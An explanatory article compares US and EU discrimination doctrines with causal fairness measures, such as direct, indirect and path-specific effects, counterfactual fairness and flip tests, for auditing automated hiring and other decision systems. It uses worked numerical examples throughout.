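# Discrimination law and causal fairness criteria in audits of automated decisions

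## What US and EU discrimination law prohibits

Discrimination law prohibits employers, landlords, lenders and some other decision-makers from disadvantaging people because of race, sex, age, disability and a few other characteristics, known as protected attributes. US and EU law both recognise two main forms of discrimination. The first is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The second is applying the same rule to everyone when it disadvantages a protected group more than others and the decision-maker cannot sufficiently justify it.

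Since the late 2010s, researchers in statistics and computer science have developed causal fairness criteria. To apply them, an analyst divides a gap between groups, such as a difference in hiring rates, among the causal routes that produce it and labels some of those routes unfair. Some of the criteria have names taken from law. Regulators now have to audit software that screens job applicants, prices loans and selects benefit claims for investigation. Whether a causal result proves anything in law depends on what a claimant must show.

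### Statutes and directives

The United States has no general discrimination statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, and its protected attributes now include disability and family status. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers lending and protects the Title VII attributes as well as age, marital status and income from public assistance. Separate federal statutes cover age and disability discrimination at work.

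EU law rests mainly on four directives, which require each member state to achieve a stated result through its own legislation. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin and has the widest reach, covering employment, social protection, healthcare, education, and goods and services available to the public, including housing. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) prohibits discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation, but only in employment and occupation. Two directives prohibit sex discrimination, *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) in goods and services and *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) in employment. All four set minimum standards, so member states can go further. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-discrimination law in Europe* that French law, for example,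 also prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability.

An auditor has to begin with these lists, because one law may cover a system that another does not. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers a credit model that gives older borrowers lower scores. None of the four EU directives does, because outside employment they protect only race or ethnic origin and sex. A challenge in Europe would have to rest on other law.

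### The four doctrines

Disparate treatment is the US doctrine against treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, generally with intent. Title VII, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to fire, refuse to hire or otherwise discriminate against an individual "because of" one of the five attributes. A federal court in California, in *SR v. Moore* (2015), equated disparate treatment with intentional discrimination. Intent here concerns the reason for the decision and does not require ill will. An employer who rejects women because of a sincere belief that the work would harm them has still acted because of sex.

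The EU counterpart, direct discrimination, occurs when someone treats a person less favourably, on grounds of a protected attribute, than they treat, have treated or would treat another person in a comparable situation. The four directives share this definition almost word for word, and none mentions the decision-maker's state of mind.

The US doctrine of disparate impact prohibits a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group, unless the decision-maker shows that the practice is necessary. The Supreme Court read the doctrine into Title VII in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has since declared this liability unconstitutional, but *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes that private plaintiffs can still sue. The housing and credit statutes contain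 no equivalent passage. The Supreme Court has read the Fair Housing Act to cover disparate impact, but whether the credit statute does so remains in dispute.

EU law defines indirect discrimination as a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage and has no objective justification. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a police force that accepts nobody shorter than 1.70 metres, a rule that does not mention sex but excludes most women.

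### How a claim proceeds in the United States

Few employers say that they rejected someone because of race, so most individual claims of disparate treatment rest on circumstantial evidence. Courts commonly assess that evidence using a three-step framework named after *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*. The claimant first presents a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a claimant in a hiring dispute can do this by showing that she applied for an available job, was qualified for it, and was rejected in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The same standard applies to claimants from majority groups.

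The employer must then produce evidence of a neutral reason, such as a weaker interview. It does not have to persuade the court that this was the true reason, because the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant throughout. The claimant may reply that the stated reason is a pretext, often by pointing to a comparator, a person outside the protected group whose interview was equally weak but who got the job.

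Title VII also offers a more lenient causal test, under which a claimant need only show that the attribute was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also contributed. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it is still liable but faces fewer remedies and, most importantly, no damages. The employer cannot plead business necessity under either test, because the U.S. Code expressly bars that defence to intentional discrimination.

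A disparate-impact claim under Title VII starts from a practice, and the burden moves differently:

1. The claimant identifies a particular employment practice and demonstrates that it causes a disparate impact. An overall imbalance in the workforce is not enough. Where an employer uses several practices, the claimant must show the effect of each one, unless the elements of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis. In that event the court may treat the whole process as one practice.
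2. The employer may show that the practice does not cause the gap, and then it need not justify the practice at all. Otherwise it must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Here the employer carries the burden of persuasion as well as of producing evidence.
3. The claimant can still win by demonstrating a less discriminatory alternative, a different practice that serves the employer's purpose with a smaller gap, which the employer refuses to adopt.

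Congress defined the standard for alternatives by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision made such claims harder to win.

### How a claim proceeds in the European Union

The EU directives use the same burden-shifting rule for direct and indirect discrimination. If the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was no breach. The respondent's burden is heavier than in a US disparate-treatment case, because offering a plausible neutral reason is not enough. Member states need not apply the rule in proceedings where the court investigates the facts.

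A claimant alleging direct discrimination might show that a colleague of another ethnic origin was treated better. If there is no such colleague, the claimant may argue that the employer would have treated a hypothetical one better. The respondent can try to prove that the protected attribute did not affect the decision, that the two situations were not comparable, or that a listed exception applies. As an example of situations that are not comparable, Directive 2004/113/EC gives healthcare services that differ because men's and women's bodies differ.

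A claimant alleging indirect discrimination under EU law must show that a neutral rule would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Statistics may prove this but are not required. The respondent's main defence is objective justification, which requires that the rule pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The necessity test also covers whether a less discriminatory rule would have sufficed, so EU law has no separate stage for that question. If less discriminatory means can achieve the same aim, the decision-maker must use them, according to *Law: Fairness and Discrimination*, an online teaching chapter adapted from the article by Weerts and colleagues. The respondent therefore has to prove that its means were necessary, whereas Title VII in the US requires the claimant to demonstrate the alternative.

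A Dutch case from 2014 went through all of these steps. The insurer Dazure set life-insurance premiums partly by postcode, as a stand-in for income, because people with lower incomes tend to die earlier. It asked the national equality body whether this was lawful. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues retrace the reasoning. The insurer did not ask about ethnicity, so there was no direct discrimination. Pricing by postcode was an apparently neutral practice, but it disadvantaged people with an immigrant background, who on average lived in poorer areas and paid more. The equality body accepted the insurer's aim of offering cheap cover that customers could easily buy online. It considered the means appropriate, because two academic experts confirmed that income predicts life expectancy, and necessary, because no equally practical alternative would have avoided the disadvantage. Dazure could therefore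 keep using postcodes. The opinion was advice to a company and not a court judgment, but it shows that an indirect-discrimination case can depend largely on justification once everyone accepts that the disparity exists.

### The doctrines compared

| Doctrine | Intent | Comparison | Statistics | Available defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Generally required | A similarly placed person outside the group, or other evidence of the reason | Optional for an individual, often central in a class claim | Narrow exceptions; business necessity is no defence |
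| Direct discrimination (EU) | Not required | A real or hypothetical person in a comparable situation | Optional | Narrow exceptions, wider for age |
| Disparate impact (US) | Not required | Outcomes of groups subject to the same practice | Normally essential | Business necessity, unless the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | Not required | The protected group and other people under the same rule | Useful but not essential | Objective justification |

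Weerts and colleagues warn against treating the US and EU terms as translations of each other, as writers on algorithms often do. Disparate treatment in US law requires discriminatory intent and direct discrimination in EU law does not, so the EU doctrine covers more cases. Direct discrimination can rarely be justified, and business necessity does not excuse disparate treatment either. The two systems therefore differ most on justification when discrimination is unintended. A US court would normally examine unintended discrimination as disparate impact and consider a business necessity defence from the employer. If an EU court finds that the same conduct was "on grounds of" sex, it will classify it as direct discrimination, and the employer cannot use the general defence of objective justification.

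Both systems make exceptions for occupational requirements. Title VII lets an employer select by religion, sex or national origin where the attribute is a "bona fide occupational qualification reasonably necessary" to the normal operation of the business. This exception does not cover race or color. The EU directives let an employer select by a characteristic related to race or another protected attribute if the characteristic is a genuine and determining requirement of the job and the requirement is proportionate. Under Directive 2000/43/EC, such selection is justified only "in very limited circumstances".

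Age is the main exception in the EU. Under Directive 2000/78/EC, member states may permit direct differences of treatment by age if a legitimate aim justifies them and the means are appropriate and necessary. One of the directive's examples is a maximum recruitment age based on the training a post requires. An audit that finds an explicit age effect in a European hiring system therefore still has to consider whether the effect is justified, whereas the same finding for ethnicity would nearly settle the inquiry. EU law also permits some single-sex services. Insurers could once price by sex, but the Court of Justice annulled the provision allowing this in 2011 (European Parliament, 2015).

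### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or that supplies a score or recommendation that someone else uses to decide. Such a system can discriminate whether it learns patterns from data or follows rules written by hand. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, includes both kinds.

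Suppose a warehouse company screens job applicants with a model trained on past employees. The model uses a test result, the length of previous jobs, gaps in employment and the distance from home to work to produce a score from 0 to 100, meant to predict who will stay for a year. A recruiter interviews applicants who score above a cut-off of 60. Sex is not among the inputs, but 240 of the 400 men who apply pass (60 per cent), compared with 160 of the 400 women (40 per cent).

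Such a gap can arise unintentionally. One cause is the training data. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a British medical school that used a program to select applicants in the 1980s. The program had learned from the staff's earlier choices, which disfavoured women and people with an immigrant background, and it reproduced that bias. Design choices are another cause. The warehouse company chose to predict whether candidates would stay for a year, and if women left more often because the shifts clashed with school hours, the model would learn to disfavour candidates who resembled them. Inputs can also act as proxies, which are formally neutral variables that stand in for a protected attribute. Employment gaps may be a proxy for sex, since women more often interrupt paid work to care for children.

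The recruiter at the end of the process does not necessarily correct any of it, and in this example never sees the applicants below the cut-off. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that people tend to follow a computer's recommendation because it looks rational or relieves them of responsibility, so partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks as fully automated ones.

A rejected woman suing the company in the United States would struggle to show disparate treatment unless she had evidence that someone chose the inputs or the cut-off to exclude women. Disparate impact would be a better fit. She would challenge the use of employment gaps or, if the elements of the score could not be separated, the score as a whole, and the company would have to defend whichever she challenged as job related. She might reply that the model predicts almost as well without the employment gaps and passes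 more women. In the EU she could use much the same facts to claim indirect discrimination, and the company would have to show that the score was necessary. If the model had used sex itself to lower women's scores, an EU court could find direct discrimination without asking what the developers intended. A US court would still have to connect that use of sex to intent by the employer, which is harder if the company bought the software without knowing how it worked.

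### The proposed causal translation

Causal fairness researchers would draw the warehouse case as a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow between variables represents an assumed causal influence. One arrow might run directly from sex to the score. Other paths run through employment gaps or distance from home, and background circumstances that affect both sex and the score may also link them.

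The proposed translation matches legal doctrines to paths in the diagram. Disparate treatment and direct discrimination correspond to the direct path from the protected attribute to the decision, while disparate impact and indirect discrimination correspond to the remaining paths. Business necessity and objective justification permit particular paths. For example, a difference that reaches the score through the test result may be lawful if the test measures something the job requires. If the translation is sound, an auditor who could measure each path would know which doctrine applies to each part of the 20-point gap and which parts the company may lawfully leave in place.

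## How a group gap is divided into causal paths

A difference in selection rates does not show how it arose. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, demonstrate this with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. They describe two hypothetical admissions processes. In one, officers ignore sex, but women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. In the other, officers ignore department and favour men. Both processes produce a gap of exactly 14 points. To tell them apart, an analyst needs a model of how sex, department and admission affect one another.

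### Causal graphs and structural causal models

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger assumption than including one, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one that may turn out to be zero. In the Berkeley graph, one arrow runs from sex to admission, and two more form a path from sex through the choice of department to admission. Department is a mediator, meaning a variable that the protected attribute influences and that in turn influences the decision.

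A confounder is a background variable linked to both the attribute and the decision without lying on a causal path between them. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives the example of an employer suspected of bias against liberals. Wealthy candidates tend to be more conservative and to attend better-known universities. Conservatives would therefore get more jobs even if the employer knew nothing about anyone's politics. Statisticians call such an association spurious.

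A causal graph shows which influences are possible but not how strong they are. A structural causal model adds that information. It consists of the observed variables, background variables for everything the analyst has not measured, a probability distribution over the background variables, and an equation for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes. Given a person's background values, the equations determine the values of all the observed variables for that person.

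### A hiring example

An employer receives applications from two equally large groups, X = 0 and X = 1. For each applicant the employer also knows whether they passed a skills test (T), whether they have a career gap (G) and whether they live in a particular region (Z), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The probability of selection is

0.30 + 0.30T − 0.10G − 0.10Z − 0.05X

An applicant from group 0 who passed the test, has no career gap and lives outside the region has a 60 per cent chance. Someone from group 1 with the same record has a 55 per cent chance.

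Group membership influences test results and career gaps, so both are mediators. Region is a confounder. The groups live in different places for historical reasons, but in this model belonging to a group does not cause anyone to live in the region, and region affects neither test results nor careers. Averaging the formula over each group gives the selection rates:

| Term | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Points for group 0 | Points for group 1 | Difference |
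|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | all | all | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Passed the test (+30) | 70% | 50% | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| Career gap (−10) | 20% | 50% | −2 | −5 | 3 |
| Lives in the region (−10) | 20% | 60% | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| Belongs to group 1 (−5) | none | all | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Selection rate | | | 47 | 29 | 18 |

The employer selects 47 per cent of group 0 and 29 per cent of group 1. Of the 18-point gap, 5 points come directly from group membership, 6 from the test, 3 from career gaps and 4 from region.

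### Interventions and counterfactuals

In a structural causal model, an intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting X to 0 for every applicant would raise the pool's test pass rate to 70 per cent and cut the share with career gaps to 20 per cent. It would not change where applicants live, because X does not influence region. Since 40 per cent of the whole pool live in the region, the selection rate after the intervention would be 0.30 + 0.21 − 0.02 − 0.04, or 45 per cent.

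The selection rate when people are assigned to group 0 by intervention is lower than the 47 per cent that the employer actually selects from that group. Members of group 0 seldom live in the region, so learning that someone belongs to the group provides evidence about their address, while assigning them to it does not. An auditor cannot reassign race or sex, and some scholars doubt that either can count as a cause, but the calculation requires only the causal model's equations.

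Let Y be the decision, Y(0) the decision an applicant would receive under X = 0, and Y(1) the decision under X = 1. An auditor can observe only one of Y(0) and Y(1) for each applicant, and the other is a counterfactual.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, set out the standard three steps for working out a counterfactual. Suppose that a background variable, spread evenly between 0 and 1, stands for everything besides group membership that affects the test. Applicants from group 0 pass if their value is below 0.7 and applicants from group 1 pass if it is below 0.5. For an applicant from group 1 who failed, the steps are as follows:

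1. Abduction: infer the background value from the evidence. Since this person failed, it must lie between 0.5 and 1.
2. Action: set X to 0, which raises the pass threshold to 0.7.
3. Prediction: recompute the result. The applicant would now pass if the value lies between 0.5 and 0.7, which is two-fifths of the possible range, so the chance of passing is 40 per cent.

The answer depends on the assumed equation as well as the pass rates, which is one reason counterfactuals about individuals are harder to establish than averages.

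### The effects that make up a gap

The total disparity is the difference between the groups' selection rates. If P(Y) is the probability of selection and the vertical bar means "among people with", then

total disparity = P(Y | X=0) − P(Y | X=1) = 0.47 − 0.29 = 0.18

Researchers often call this quantity the total variation and subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign.

The total effect compares two interventions, one that sets everyone's X to 0 and one that sets it to 1:

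total effect = P(Y(0)) − P(Y(1)) = 0.45 − 0.31 = 0.14

The total effect covers everything that group membership causes, whether directly or through mediators. To separate the direct effect from the mediated one, an analyst has to imagine a case that combines X = 0 with the mediator values that would occur under X = 1. Let W stand for the mediators, here the test result and career gaps, and W(1) for their values under X = 1. Then Y(0, W(1)) is the decision if the employer's formula received X = 0 but the applicant had the test result and career gaps they would have under X = 1.

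*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives a physical example of activating one causal path without another. Smoking exposes a person to both nicotine and smoke. Suppose that smoke affects health only by causing lung cancer, while nicotine affects it in other ways. A nicotine patch gives a non-smoker the nicotine without the smoke, so it activates only the nicotine path.

The natural direct effect uses the mixed situation to isolate the direct arrow:

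natural direct effect = P(Y(0, W(1))) − P(Y(1)) = 0.36 − 0.31 = 0.05

The natural direct effect is the change in the selection rate if the employer treated everyone as a member of group 0 while their test results and careers stayed as they would be in group 1. It is called "natural" because these mediators keep the values each person would have had anyway. In a controlled direct effect, the analyst instead sets them to chosen values.

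The natural indirect effect is what remains of the total effect:

natural indirect effect = P(Y(0)) − P(Y(0, W(1))) = 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09

The natural direct effect is the change in the average outcome if people's group became 0 but their test results and careers stayed the same. The natural indirect effect is the further change if their test results and careers also became those of group 0. The two effects always add up to the total effect, because the average outcome with only the group changed is added in one and subtracted in the other.

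The spurious effect is the part of the disparity that group membership does not cause:

spurious effect = [P(Y | X=0) − P(Y(0))] − [P(Y | X=1) − P(Y(1))] = 0.02 − (−0.02) = 0.04

Each bracket compares a group's actual selection rate with the rate the whole pool would have if everyone were assigned to that group. In the example, the difference comes entirely from region.

The natural indirect effect of 9 points lumps the skills test together with career gaps. A path-specific effect separates them. For a chosen path or set of paths,

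path-specific effect = P(Y(0 on the chosen paths, 1 on all others)) − P(Y(1))

*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains that variables on the chosen paths behave as if the attribute had one value, while all other variables behave as if it had the other. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a two-pass procedure for computing this. The analyst first draws a person's background values and computes every variable under the original value of the attribute. The analyst then changes the attribute and recomputes each variable in turn, using the new values of its causes along the chosen paths and the original values of all its other causes. The result is 0.37 − 0.31, or 6 points, for the path through the test and 0.34 − 0.31, or 3 points, for the path through career gaps.

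### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow among dozens of variables is difficult, and experts may disagree about many of them. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore use a template, the standard fairness model, which sorts all the variables into four sets:

- X, the protected attribute
- Z, confounders that the attribute does not influence
- W, mediators that the attribute may influence
- Y, the outcome

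Arrows run from X to W and Y, from Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. A two-headed arrow between X and Z represents unmeasured shared causes, so the analyst need not decide why, for example, race and neighbourhood are correlated. The model otherwise assumes that no hidden variable confounds the relationships between the sets. Under these assumptions, the analyst can leave the arrows within Z and within W unspecified, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these arrows make no difference to the population-level effects defined above.

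One example is the use of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in Broward County, Florida. X is race, Z is age and sex, and W is the number of juvenile offences, the number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Y is a high-risk classification, which non-white defendants received 9 percentage points more often than white defendants. The template divides those 9 points into a direct effect of race, an effect through criminal record and charge, and an association through age and sex.

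The decomposition itself is a sum:

total disparity = natural direct effect + natural indirect effect + spurious effect

Plečko and Bareinboim define the indirect effect in the reverse direction, so it enters their version with a minus sign, but the arithmetic is the same. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, had already derived a version that is easier to picture because it follows the members of one group. In the hiring example, the employer selects 29 per cent of the actual applicants from group 1. If the employer treated them as members of group 0, the rate would rise to 34 per cent. If they also had the test results and careers they would have had in group 0, it would rise to 43 per cent. The last 4 points of the gap are the difference between these applicants and the actual members of group 0, fewer of whom live in the region. Researchers still use this form,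 for instance in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026).

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to the Adult dataset, a set of US census records often used as a benchmark. Women were about 19 points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect accounted for about 16 of those points. "Direct" means only that the effect does not pass through the mediators in the graph. If an auditor in the hiring example had no data on career gaps, the 3 points that pass through career gaps would be counted in the direct effect, raising it from 5 points to 8.

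Researchers also disagree about whether the spurious part is discrimination. Binkyte and colleagues exclude this part because the attribute does not cause it. Zhang and Bareinboim count it as indirect discrimination. They have in mind redlining, in which a bank refuses service to certain districts and thereby turns away mostly minority customers. On their view, an assessment of the employer should include the 4 points from region.

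### Interactions and the order of the steps

The hiring gap can be split into separate parts of 5, 6, 3 and 4 points only because the employer's formula is additive. A career gap lowers an applicant's score by 10 points whatever their group, test result or region. Real scoring models often contain interactions, in which the weight of one factor depends on another.

Suppose the employer penalises career gaps only in group 1. The selection rate for group 1 stays at 29 per cent, but the rate for group 0 rises to 49 per cent, so the gap is now 20 points. The test still accounts for 6 of them and region for 4. The remaining 10 points can be divided in two ways, depending on which change the analyst makes first to the situation of group 1:

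| Order of changes | Direct effect | Effect through career gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment first, then careers | 10 | 0 |
| Careers first, then treatment | 7 | 3 |

Treating group 1 as group 0 removes the 5-point deduction. It also removes the penalty for career gaps, which had lowered the group's average by another 5 points because half its members have a gap. After that, making career gaps rarer has no effect. If the analyst instead starts by reducing the share of people with career gaps from 50 to 20 per cent, the group's average rises by 3 points. Changing the treatment then adds 7 points, 5 from removing the deduction and 2 from removing the penalty for the remaining career gaps.

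Both calculations are correct. The disputed 3 points exist only because group 1 has more career gaps and the employer also penalises gaps in that group, so they belong jointly to both paths. Zhang and Bareinboim's formula therefore has two versions. One starts from the disadvantaged group's actual situation and gives a direct effect of 10 points here, while the other starts from the advantaged group's and gives 7. An auditor who reports a single direct effect for a model with interactions has chosen one of these starting points and should state which in the report.

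Interactions can also hide an effect. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that disfavours women among younger applicants and men among older applicants, by 20 points in each case. The pool contains equal numbers of younger and older people, so the two effects cancel out and the natural direct effect is zero, although the company uses sex in every decision. For women alone, the effect is a disadvantage of between 3 and 4 points, because the women in this pool tend to be younger. Calculating the effect separately for each age group shows the full 20 points. An average direct effect of zero therefore does not show that a decision ignores the attribute, although a nonzero effect does show that the decision depends directly on it, if the model is right.

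### Counterfactual fairness

The effects described so far measure a gap. A fairness criterion adds a rule about which effects have to be zero. Kusner and colleagues proposed one of the best-known rules, counterfactual fairness. A decision satisfies it if, for a person with a given record, the probability of each outcome would be the same had the protected attribute been different:

P(Y(0) | X=1, W=w, Z=z) = P(Y(1) | X=1, W=w, Z=z)

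The same must hold for people in group 0. Changing the attribute also changes everything it influences, so this is not a comparison between two people with identical records.

An applicant from group 1 who failed the test, has a career gap and lives outside the region has a 15 per cent chance of selection under the employer's formula. In group 0, by the three steps above, the same applicant would have had a 40 per cent chance of passing the test. If a similar equation governs career gaps, they would also have had only a 40 per cent chance of having one. Their chance of selection would then have been 0.30 + 0.12 − 0.04, or 38 per cent, so the decision is not counterfactually fair.

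Kusner and colleagues show that a system will satisfy the criterion if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence. In the hiring example, that would rule out the skills test, at least in its raw form, and permit region. To handle cases like region, they argue that any cause of a protected attribute should also count as protected. If race is protected, so is the race of a person's mother. Plečko and Bareinboim consider this unrealistic, because location and race can be correlated through a long shared history in which neither causes the other and nobody has recorded the common causes.

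The criterion does not require a system to ignore the protected attribute, and sometimes it requires the opposite. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that knows who drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simplified linear version,

red car = α × race + β × aggression

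accidents = γ × aggression

An insurer that predicts accidents from the car's colour alone will overcharge the racial group that is more likely to drive red cars. If it uses race as well, the best linear prediction is (γ/β) × (red car − α × race), which equals γ × aggression. The formula uses race only to cancel race's effect on the choice of car, so the price is counterfactually fair.

A more serious problem is that counterfactual fairness concerns the total effect, in which opposite effects can cancel. In Plečko and Bareinboim's example, women at a company perform better than men, but an executive pays men more for equal performance, by an amount that exactly offsets the women's advantage. Every woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair even though the company underpays women for their work.

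### Path-specific criteria

Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination more narrowly, as an effect of the protected attribute along paths that someone has judged unacceptable. Under this definition, an employer may use a skills test that one group passes more often if the path through the test is judged acceptable, but the protected attribute must not directly affect the decision. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that if every path counts as unfair, the individual version of the criterion is the same as counterfactual fairness.

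The choice of paths can change the result for an individual considerably. The applicant with a 15 per cent chance would have had a 38 per cent chance if the change of group had affected every causal path. If the path through the test is allowed, the failed test stays in place and the comparison chance falls to 26 per cent. If the path through career gaps is allowed as well, only the direct deduction counts as unfair, and the comparison chance is 20 per cent.

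Nabi and Shpitser apply their criterion to averages. They look for the probability distribution closest to the observed data in which the unfair path-specific effect is zero or within chosen limits. They then make predictions from that distribution, averaging over the mediators on the unfair paths. If the path through career gaps is unfair, the system ignores whether a particular applicant has a career gap.

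Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this throws away useful information. Under their criterion, a decision about an individual is fair if it matches the one the person would have received had their protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. They keep the mediator but subtract the part they estimate comes from the protected attribute. In a linear model, this means subtracting the unfair path-specific effect from the prediction. If the direct path and the path through career gaps are both unfair, the correction adds 8 points to the chance of every applicant in group 1. The group's selection rate rises to 37 per cent, and the remaining 10-point gap comes from the test and region. Within each group, an applicant with a career gap still has a lower chance than an otherwise identical applicant without one.

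None of these methods determines which paths are unfair. For Nabi and Shpitser, that depends on the job. A fitness test that fewer women pass may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants, even though the causal graph is the same.

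## Disparate treatment and the direct effect

Claims of disparate treatment and direct discrimination both depend on a hypothetical comparison. To decide whether an employer rejected a woman "because of" or "on grounds of" her sex, a court considers how the employer would have treated a man in the same position. The natural direct effect is based on a comparison with the same structure, in which the applicant's sex changes but her test result and career history stay the same.

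Plečko and Bareinboim argue that disparate treatment corresponds to the direct effect. They start from a common way of proving disparate treatment, showing that a similarly situated person outside the protected class would not have suffered the same outcome. They take "similarly situated" to mean that everything except the protected attribute stays constant, and conclude that the doctrine concerns the direct path. In the 2024 version of their work, they describe the absence of a direct effect as the minimum that fairness requires.

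### Causation in US law

The Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) concerned three employers who had allegedly fired workers for being gay or transgender. The majority held that "because of" in Title VII incorporates but-for causation. To apply this test, a court changes one fact at a time, such as the worker's sex, and asks whether the outcome would change. Events often have several but-for causes. For example, a collision may happen both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn. An employer is therefore liable if sex was a but-for cause of a dismissal, even if other factors mattered more.

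Whether changing a person's sex changes the outcome depends on what is held constant. The employers argued that they would have fired gay women as readily as gay men. The Supreme Court compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, whom the employers would have kept. An auditor faces the same choice when coding data. Suppose a personnel system lowers the score of every employee whose record contains the label "gay". Changing a man's recorded sex to female while keeping the label makes the record that of a gay woman, and the score stays the same. If the record instead lists his partner's sex, and the system penalises same-sex couples, the same change raises the score because the couple is no longer recorded as same-sex. The employer's policy is the same in both cases and Title VII prohibits it, but an auditor would find a direct effect of sex only with the second coding.

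Earlier in 2020, the Supreme Court applied the but-for standard to Section 1981, the 1866 statute prohibiting race discrimination in contracts, in *Comcast Corporation v. National Association of African American-Owned Media*. A television company owned by the African American entrepreneur Byron Allen alleged that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. As *It Could Have Been Worse* explains, the parties disagreed about whether it was enough to allege that race was a motivating factor. The Court unanimously required the company to allege but-for causation. According to the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*, that burden stays the same throughout the lawsuit.

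Title VII claimants can still rely on the more lenient motivating-factor test, and the choice of test matters when a system uses a cut-off. Suppose the warehouse company knowingly used a model that deducted 5 points from every Black applicant, with a cut-off of 60. A Black applicant whose other details earn 63 points receives 58 and is rejected, so race is a but-for cause of the rejection. Another whose other details earn 45 points receives 40 and would have failed anyway. The direct effect on the score is 5 points for both, but only the first could prove but-for causation under Section 1981. The second could still argue under Title VII that race was a motivating factor, but probably couldn't recover damages.

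### Causation in UK and EU law

UK discrimination law developed alongside the EU directives and uses similar definitions. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that a claimant succeeds if the protected attribute had a significant influence on the decision, even an unconscious one. Later courts took "significant" to mean more than trivial. The EU directives do not contain the phrase "significant influence". Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, describes their causation requirement as less favourable treatment because of a protected ground. While the UK was still a member state, its Court of Appeal read the EU burden-of-proof rule strictly, requiring an employer to prove, once the burden had shifted, that the attribute played no part whatsoever in the treatment.

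A protected characteristic can be a but-for cause of a decision without making that decision direct discrimination. In the UK case *B v A* (2007), a solicitor dismissed a female employee he had been in a relationship with because he believed she was seeing another man. He would not have had the relationship with a male employee, so she would have kept her job but for her sex. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was not sex discrimination, because he had dismissed her out of jealousy and her sex explained only how the situation had arisen.

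In a causal graph, the path in *B v A* runs from sex through the relationship to the dismissal. If the relationship is held constant, changing the employee's sex makes no difference, because a jealous employer would also have dismissed a male partner. Sex therefore has a total effect but no direct effect. The decision supports the proposal to equate direct discrimination with the direct effect, and counts against testing for it with counterfactual fairness, which includes every effect of the attribute. It also shows, as *Bostock* does, that judges must decide which circumstances to hold constant before anyone can calculate a direct effect.

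### How a flip test works

An auditor can imitate the court's comparison with a flip test, which means running a system twice on the same case with only the protected attribute, or a signal of it, changed. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) mention an earlier version called the twin test, in which identical twins who differ only in gender should receive identical predictions. A flip test of a hiring system has five steps:

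1. Collect applications that resemble those the system handles in practice.
2. Copy each application and change the applicant's recorded sex. If the system has no such field, change a signal of sex, such as the first name.
3. Run both copies through the same version of the system with the same settings.
4. Record the difference in score and whether the applicant crosses the cut-off.
5. Average the differences, and look separately at the applicants whose result changed.

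In the hiring formula from the previous section, flipping group membership changes every applicant's chance by 5 points, and the natural direct effect is also 5 points. In a system with interactions, the change varies between applicants. Its average over the members of one group is the direct effect for that group.

Human recruiters are harder to test than software. A recruiter who sees the same application twice may remember it, and one who notices the experiment may behave differently. Researchers therefore usually send matched applications to many employers, which can reveal discrimination across a labour market but gives little evidence about any single decision. An auditor can reset software to the same state before every run and repeat the test thousands of times.

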